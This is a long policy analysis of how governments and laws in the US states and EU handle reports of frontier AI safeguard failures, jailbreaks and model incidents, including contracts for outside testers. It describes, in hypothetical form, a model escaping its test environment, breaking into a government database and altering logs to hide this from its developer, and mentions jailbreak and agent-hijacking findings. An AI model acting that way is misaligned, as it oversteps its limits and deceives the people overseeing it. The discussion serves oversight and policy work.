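In September President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA then issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident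 Response Practices*.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before Lutnick's first letter. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

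Under section 3, officials had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
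2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose which partners get the model early.

In the order, the 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although commentators often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer wanted selected companies to have a new model on 1 September, officials could have it from 2 August, and the public would get it on some later date that the order does not set. Trump also did not specify what happens if officials find something alarming.

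The order gives Commerce a small role, requiring the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. It does not mention CAISI, so the most experienced civilian testers have no guaranteed role. The NSA, which had reportedly pushed for export controls on Anthropic, decides which models are covered.

Section 3 covers models before release and does not address flaws found afterwards. A distributor in Amazon's position would still have no official reporting line, as Amazon had none in June. Developers also get no legal protection for taking part, because Trump's order includes a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government. Commerce could still send a letter to a company that had submitted its model and satisfied every reviewer.

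The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not describe its contents or say when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to industry representatives the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials didn't let anyone photograph or scan it, so even the companies that attended have had to rely partly on memory.

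Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited on 4 August. They said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define those terms. One participant later summarised the definition as "you know what I mean". During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. Several offices would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which makes sense because safeguards often change late in development.

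Open-weight models are exempt. This is a large gap if the concern is what attackers can do, since a developer can't withdraw a model or repair its safeguards once people have copies. The exemption is also understandable, because a 30-day review does little about models that foreign developers release without asking. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*, an article in The Daily Signal, that officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

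The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions. By late 2026 a few large developers had seen it, but outsiders could not tell whether it was working. Some smaller firms may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

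### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Trump also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them. If ten companies scan the same open-source program, its volunteer maintainers may receive ten reports of one bug and miss a more serious one. Under section 2(d) of the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that the flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the repairs. Companies take part voluntarily.

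The White House launched the vulnerability clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It was already operating by then, with open-source software providers among the participants, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Two weeks later, Mayer Brown (2026) thought key questions about it remained open.

Under the order, Gold Eagle handles software flaws rather than jailbreaks. The two are easy to confuse here, partly because Anthropic listed taking part in Gold Eagle under its promises to share information about safeguards. If Fable 5 found an unknown flaw in a banking program, the flaw would belong in the clearinghouse, which could get a patch to the banks. The prompt that got Fable to look for the flaw would not belong there, because only Anthropic can repair Fable's safeguards. Gold Eagle could have done almost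 nothing with Amazon's report, since the researchers had used publicly catalogued flaws and ones they had planted themselves.

### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first letter lifting controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, Semafor reported. The administration had asked OpenAI to start with a smaller group while officials looked into security concerns, according to reports summarised by Mondaq. OpenAI had also put the model through government reviews, which it called unsustainable.

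None of these accounts mentions a jailbreak or an outside tester's report as a reason for the request, and Commerce is not publicly known to have sent OpenAI a letter requiring a licence. Yet that evening each company could offer its most powerful model only to organisations the government had accepted, Anthropic because of a legal ban with a partial exemption and OpenAI because it had agreed to the request.

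OpenAI's route was much less disruptive because the company never had to take GPT-5.6 away from people who already depended on it. In contrast, the government reportedly gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic had to cut off every Fable 5 user. If officials restrict a model, doing so before launch is better for nearly everyone.

A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Legion could sue over Lutnick's letter, and members of Congress could ask which law authorised it, but an OpenAI customer left off the list in June would have struggled to identify a government decision to challenge. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's models, so its consent is weak evidence that the arrangement was voluntary.

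### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it will hack into other systems.
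- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Audit results therefore go to the company's own directors. The accord does not require anyone to send them to the government. It sets no penalties, creates no certification process and names no agency to supervise the companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding". If an auditor found a universal jailbreak in a signatory's model, the auditor would report it to the board committee, and officials would learn of it only if the company told them under some other promise or law.

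*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the accord still has some force because the companies made their promises in public, so the Federal Trade Commission could penalise those that break them. The commission pursues businesses that deceive the public, and a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor would be easy to pursue. Most failures would be harder to prove. The accord doesn't specify what auditors must test, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an undemanding one.

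Directors have reasons to act on a bad audit, because shareholders could sue them for ignoring it and the report would be damaging evidence after an accident. So the accord may well make the companies more careful without giving the government any information.

On 4 October, after the accord, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The deadline would fall around the start of February 2027.

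### Earlier federal reporting rules

For a time, the federal government did require reports. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies training the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results, including how well a model found software flaws and wrote exploits. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and no final rule is known to have followed.

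### Licensing without a statute, or quick cooperation

Critics with quite different politics say the present arrangement is a disguised licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that Trump's order had created an involuntary approval system, citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

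Critics are right that a cautious developer will treat the framework as compulsory, although ignoring it breaks no law. The administration can reply that Trump expressly ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Lutnick imposed a licence requirement under other powers ten days after Trump signed that text, and he has kept the option of doing so again. Kessler's remark to Congress about the tools BIS has gives developers another reason for caution.

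The term "licensing" is misleading in one respect, because a licence gives its holder something to rely on. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval for Fable 5 but lost the model three days after launch. A developer under this system has to seek approval, as it would for a licence, but may get little security from it.

The main argument for cooperation is speed. Officials wrote the framework in two months, while Congress had still not passed a law on reporting AI incidents as of September. BGR considers the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The Cato Institute prefers flexible commitments because detailed rules set in advance tend to be too prescriptive and can harm innovation. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the department had worked "in just two weeks" to protect security while keeping America in the lead.

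But those two weeks are poor evidence that voluntary cooperation works. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable, and he did not agree. He moved quickly afterwards because the government had shut down his product. OpenAI's staged release is a better example, although the Anthropic order put pressure on OpenAI too.

Cooperation works reasonably well for testing before release, since developers want to avoid a ban and CAISI has skilled testers. It works less well for problems found later. Axios's sources said that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, backed by the power to investigate.

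Secrecy makes the voluntary approach harder to defend. The government has good reason to classify its cyber benchmarks, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn what officials can't detect. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for who submits a model, who reviews it and how a company can object. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

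Congress could require reports without requiring licences. Biden's order required companies to disclose test results but not to get permission before releasing a model. Under a similar law, officials would learn of more findings and have less power over launches, which should appeal to some of those who object to the present system as arbitrary. Several US states and the European Union already require certain reports by law.

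## What the law requires developers to report

When Amazon told Anthropic about the way around Fable 5's safeguards, the European Union and California already had reporting laws for frontier AI, but neither law seems to have required Anthropic to report such a finding to a government. New York had passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed another on 6 July 2026, six days after Commerce lifted its controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). All four laws put the duty to report on the developer, and mostly apply it only after harm has happened.

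Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of fault.

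The Act doesn't define undue delay in days. The deadlines come from the safety chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Independent experts wrote the code to help developers show that they comply with the Act, and signing is voluntary. Anthropic has signed it. Companies that haven't signed must still report serious incidents, but they have no fixed deadline.

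The three US laws are similar. The first was the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto her state's bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor compromised on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which follows California's text in most places. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

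| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
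| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and security interests | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
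| In force | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2028 |

The 24-hour reports required by the US laws go to a suitable authority, such as the police, which may not be the office listed in the table.

The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists reporting among the duties that begin in 2028. But the act sets that date for other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and its section on incidents gives no date, so the reporting duty could begin earlier.

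All three states require every frontier developer to report, but they can fine only "large" ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even for these companies, the fines are small. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in turnover up to $300 million for failing to report, while California could fine it $1 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

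The United Kingdom has no comparable law for frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute learns about problems from its own tests and from what companies choose to tell it.

### What counts as an incident

Under the three US laws, a critical safety incident is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
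- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

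So only deception by a model can trigger a report before anyone has been hurt. In explaining the law's purpose, California's legislators wrote that prompt reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged in frontier models, but a developer that discovers such a capability in a deployed model doesn't have to report it as an incident.

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Mythos 5 and nobody was injured, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Yet an export-control official would want to know about it more than about almost any jailbreak, because the thief would have the model itself. California's legislators evidently considered a broader definition, because the part of SB 53 that protects employees who raise concerns also counts weight theft that damages property, while the reporting part does not.

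The EU's Code handles this case better, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and expressly including the theft of model weights. The other deadlines are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A developer has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

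But the Code can't widen the Act, and the Act's definition of a serious incident lists the same harms without mentioning cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident until it leads to one of those harms. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

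The Commission's guidance doesn't settle this either. Its draft guidelines of September 2025 concern Article 73, a separate duty for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medicine, and the Commission says in them that it is not addressing the duty under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) summarises the guidelines as covering incidents that cause or "may cause" serious harm, a standard that would be much broader if it applied under Article 55. For general-purpose models, the Commission has published a reporting template that follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

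There are good reasons not to require developers to report every jailbreak. Every frontier model has them, so the reports would overwhelm a small state office with findings it can't evaluate or fix. The office would also hold a collection of working attacks that hackers would want to steal. But these reasons don't justify exempting universal jailbreaks, which are rarer and much more dangerous. Legislators could require reports above a certain score on one of the new severity scales, once people trust the scores.

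### Reports from outsiders

None of the four laws requires an outside tester to report what it finds. Each of the US state laws requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and defines a developer as whoever trained the model or began training it. Amazon trains its own models but didn't train Fable 5, so neither reselling Fable through its cloud service nor investing in Anthropic gave it a duty to report Fable's failures.

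California, New York and Illinois must each set up a way for members of the public to voluntarily report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The reporter also has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A tester with access only to the public product could struggle to do this, because the developer usually holds the evidence about whether a model deceived its monitors or who accessed its weights.

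The EU's Code requires signatories to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the company or the authorities. This helps outsiders who want to report an incident but doesn't require them to.

A private tester can still affect the deadlines by reporting to the developer. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses the second test. If a tester sends the developer convincing logs of a qualifying incident on a Monday, the developer has until the same time on Thursday to report it, even if its investigation has barely begun. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that investigates slowly can more easily argue that it had not yet discovered one.

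Under the Code, some testers' findings can also reach the AI Office before a model's launch. Developers who sign must submit a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. The report must include any available reports from independent evaluators who took part in the required tests, as far as confidentiality allows, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These materials are much better evidence than a verbal account. However, the requirement mainly covers evaluators involved in the developer's own assessment, and Amazon's researchers found their bypass after launch.

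### What auditors pass on

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. California's legislators considered annual audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but left them out of the final law. New York's legislators also dropped audits.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, so Amazon couldn't audit Anthropic while it owned a stake in the company. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

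The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The audit examines the company's procedures, so the auditor doesn't have to attack the model and could approve a company with weak safeguards as long as it had followed its published framework. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the act, so an auditor who found an unreported incident would have to mention it only if it showed a failure in one of the duties the audit covers.

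The auditor gives its report to the developer and doesn't have to send the state anything. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material it removed and why. A description of a working jailbreak would be an obvious thing to remove, and it should be removed from a public document. But the state's copy has the same redactions, and the act lets the developer keep them even when officials ask for access.

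The developer may also require the auditor to keep what it sees confidential and may restrict note-taking. So an auditor who discovers a serious flaw must describe certain failings to the company but has no duty to warn officials.

### A bypass that harmed nobody

Suppose an outside tester tells a developer that it has got past a model's safeguards, as Amazon did, and nobody is known to have used the technique to cause harm.

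A jailbreak alone doesn't start a reporting deadline in California, because it doesn't involve anyone accessing or altering the model's weights, being injured or losing control of the model. The provision on deception doesn't apply either, because it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a person who deceives the model or its classifiers. The result will be the same in New York and Illinois once their laws apply.

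The severity of the bypass has little effect on whether a developer must report it. If someone posted a universal jailbreak online that gave every Fable user the abilities of Mythos 5, Anthropic would have no incident to report until people used it to do enormous damage. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger wouldn't change this, because it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident.

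If attackers caused a disaster, the developer might argue that its model added nothing. Under the state laws, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's argument in June that the flaws in the open-source code were already publicly known would help it here, but its main defence, that other AI models could find the same flaws, would not.

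There is no serious incident here, so the EU's reporting deadlines of two to 15 days don't start. A signatory may still have to update its Model Report if the bypass materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The Code gives the example of a "near miss", where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It's debatable whether a controlled test counts as one, because Amazon's researchers were never going to attack anyone but a malicious user might have found the same technique.

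If the developer decides an update is necessary, it has a "reasonable" time to finish it, then five business days after approving it to give the AI Office access. If it decides otherwise, the Office should usually still receive an updated report on the company's most capable models every six months. That report might mention a jailbreak as a known limitation of the safeguards, long after the developer had dealt with it.

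The Commission no longer has to wait for these reports. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules through requests for information, access to models or recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It did not have those powers when Amazon tested Fable. It could now ask a developer for a private tester's findings if it needed them to check compliance.

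California can reach a case like this indirectly, because it can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, even without an incident. Anthropic promised in June to notify federal officials of significant jailbreaks. If it wrote that promise into its California framework, the state's attorney general could sue it for breaking the promise, which would make a voluntary commitment to the federal government enforceable under state law. A cautious company might therefore leave such promises out of its framework.

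### A model inside a government system

The other case involves a model that acts on its own. Suppose that at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that a model has escaped from its test environment and entered a government benefits database without permission. The model read some records, but nobody was hurt and the database kept working.

In California and New York, whether a developer must report an intrusion by its model depends on whether the model deceived the developer. If the model used a stolen password to read records, in full view of the developer's monitoring, the intrusion is serious but is not a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and reading records causes far less damage than the $1 billion threshold.

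If the model also altered its activity logs to hide its actions from the developer, that could qualify as deception, provided it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to provoke that kind of deception, and a test of hacking skills usually has a different purpose.

| Regime | Bypass with no known harm | Intrusion without deception | Intrusion that the model hides from its developer |
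|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | No incident deadline; the Model Report may need an update | Saturday 6 March, if the breach is a serious incident | Saturday 6 March, if the breach is a serious incident |
| California | Never starts | Never starts | Tuesday 16 March, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York | Never starts | Never starts | 9 am on Thursday 4 March, on the same condition |
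| Illinois | Never starts | Never starts | 9 am on Thursday 4 March, on the same condition and if the duty has begun |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI duty | No frontier AI duty | No frontier AI duty |

These dates assume the developer understood what had happened as soon as it learned of the intrusion. If the government agency noticed a strange login in January but the developer didn't connect it to its model until 1 March, the EU deadline would run from 1 March, because the Code's reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

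The EU deadline would be earlier, on Wednesday 3 March, if the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report has to describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The developer would then owe updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer would also have to analyse the root cause, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. EU officials can therefore learn about a jailbreak when it helps explain an incident, even though a jailbreak alone doesn't count as one. The Code's deadlines don't specify whether an intrusion into an American database counts.

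Read literally, the US laws don't start the 24-hour deadline when a model has endangered lives but has neither hurt anyone nor deceived its developer, because there is no critical safety incident yet. If the model had entered an ambulance dispatch system, for example, someone might die within hours. This is a flaw, since the deadline seems meant for such emergencies. A sensible developer would call the authorities anyway, and a court might read the provision more generously. Legislators could fix this by extending the 24-hour duty to events that are about to cause death or injury.

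New York may not need new legislation to cover more of these cases. Its new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the RAISE Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require reports of unauthorised intrusions or universal jailbreaks, but developers would probably argue that it was rewriting the legislature's definition.

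### Whether the reports can reach export-control officials

California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services can share incident reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois law is similar, and New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities". None of the laws names or excludes BIS or the National Security Agency, so BIS could use a state report as evidence for an is-informed letter.

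California and Illinois officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's officials may consider those risks but don't have to. Large developers must also send all three states a summary, usually every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's law expressly allows its office to share these summaries with other parts of government, while the sharing provisions in California and Illinois don't mention them. The summaries could interest national security officials more than incident reports do, because a developer may use them to describe a dangerous ability before the model has harmed anyone or been released to the public.

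An incident report would be weak evidence for an export control, because it needs to include little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It might also come late. In June, Commerce acted within about a day of Amazon's call to officials, whereas California gives a developer 15 days to report, and state officials then decide whether to share anything. A 24-hour report could be faster, because the developer can send it directly to a federal law enforcement agency if that is the appropriate authority.

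Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and national governments share confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with those countries. An American export-control agency might qualify as a regulator under such an agreement, but an intelligence service would be less likely to.

If a state passed a report to BIS, the public might never find out. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the annual summaries that the states must produce are anonymised and don't have to list such transfers. California's summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

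Federal agencies could also become the main recipients of incident reports. All three states let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, if the state has designated it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California and New York limit this option to incident reporting, while Illinois also requires the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessment and audits. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each report at the same time, but California would not.

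Because guidance documents can qualify, a state might designate voluntary federal practices, such as the federal agencies' practices for AI incidents. It would first have to decide whether advice that companies are free to ignore is at least as strict as its own rules. If the state designated the practices, a developer that declared it would follow them and then failed to do so would be violating state law.

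SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal testing agreement counted as a contract and barred the developer from disclosing the test results, the developer might not have to report an incident to California.

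## What outside testers may tell officials, and where their interests conflict

No frontier AI law in Europe or the US states requires outside testers to report a safeguard failure, so those laws left Amazon free to choose whom to tell about Fable 5. It told Anthropic first and senior officials soon afterwards. Most testers have less freedom, because many have signed confidentiality agreements with the developer, and those who haven't may still lose their accounts or be sued for testing without permission.

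### Four routes for a finding

Suppose a tester gets a frontier model to write attack code that its safeguards should have blocked. She can report this to the developer, the government, or a body that coordinates such reports, or she can publish the finding.

Most security researchers would report a flaw to the developer first. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, then tells others after an agreed time. She sends the prompts, the answers and the model version. The developer reproduces the problem, repairs it and ideally lets her check the repair. Only the developer can retrain its classifiers, and because the report is private, few people learn the technique before the repair.

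Time spent with the developer can also correct testers' first assessment of a flaw, which may be too mild or too alarming. In 2025 the US government's testers at CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

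The weakness of this route is that the developer judges how serious its own flaw is. It may decide there is little to fix, as Anthropic more or less did in June, and it rarely has a legal duty to tell anyone else.

A tester who distrusts the developer might go to the government, which can act even if the company won't cooperate. But the United States has no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. A tester could contact CAISI or the cybersecurity agency CISA, or go to the police. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, reported a break-in to law enforcement in July before anyone had connected it to OpenAI's testing, according to Fortune (2026). But Hugging Face was the victim and owed the intruder no confidentiality.

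BIS takes tips about suspected violations of export rules through an online form and a telephone hotline. Someone who learns that a banned Chinese firm is buying chips through an intermediary can report it there, but a jailbreak breaks no export rule, so these channels don't cover it. In 2023 BIS also told companies that reporting another firm's violation could count in their favour if they later faced enforcement themselves, which gives companies a reason to report their rivals.

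Without a proper channel, access to officials depends on the caller's status. A graduate student could not phone the Treasury Secretary the way Amazon's chief executive could. The caller also loses control of the finding. Officials may be unable to check it, or may respond with whatever legal power is most readily available.

A coordinating body is useful when one flaw affects several companies. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software flaws to affected companies for decades, and normally publishes them after 45 days. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the center can't force companies to fix flaws, and if developers can't fix a jailbreak within 45 days, publishing it mostly helps attackers.

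Companies can also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which included Amazon and Anthropic, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Amazon therefore had a way to alert several large developers at once to a technique that might also work on their models. Nobody has reported that it did so in June. Members compete, so they have reasons to share less than they know. Officials learn of a shared finding only if somebody passes it on.

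Publishing a result bypasses all these gatekeepers, lets other researchers check it, and puts pressure on the developer to respond. In 2024 Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that publicly embarrassing companies was the only channel that had any effect, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. But attackers can also use a published jailbreak, possibly before anyone has fixed the flaw it exploits.

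Government testing bodies have tried to balance openness with secrecy. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. According to a UK AISI summary, it also allows evaluators to withhold sensitive details about jailbreaks. These aims conflict because anyone repeating a jailbreak test needs the prompt. Amazon, which kept its whole report private, could have published its success rates and the list of models it tested while giving the prompts to a few trusted laboratories.

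### What the contracts allow

A tester under contract may have only the first route. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with testers who examine models before release. The main terms are:

- Testers must keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. This includes their own results from unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement itself.
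- They may publish non-commercial research if OpenAI has first reviewed and approved it in writing.
- In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover published research on a version that OpenAI has made generally available.
- That excerpt also permits disclosures required by law or a court order, but the tester must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

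Suppose a tester working under these terms finds a universal jailbreak four days before a launch, and OpenAI decides to go ahead anyway. She can't warn CAISI without permission. The exception for disclosures required by law doesn't help, because no frontier AI law requires her to report. A court order would release her, but the court would have to know she had something to disclose.

After the launch, the tester can try the technique on the public version and may be able to publish what she finds. But testers often get a version with fewer safeguards, which OpenAI may never release, and results from that version stay confidential. Those results may be the most useful to an official who wants to know what the model can do once its safeguards fail.

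OpenAI has legitimate reasons for this secrecy. A leak could reveal an unreleased product or teach people how to attack it. Attackers also target outside testers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they got nothing sensitive. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a security company.

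Those reasons justify control over publication much better than they justify a ban on confidential reports to the government. CAISI already tests OpenAI's models and handles its secrets. A clause allowing testers to tell CAISI about a serious safeguard failure would reveal little to competitors, and OpenAI could ask for a copy of any report they sent.

METR's terms have become more open over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits, done entirely under non-disclosure agreements. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it still sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to a few of its staff. But it now tells readers more about what it has left out.

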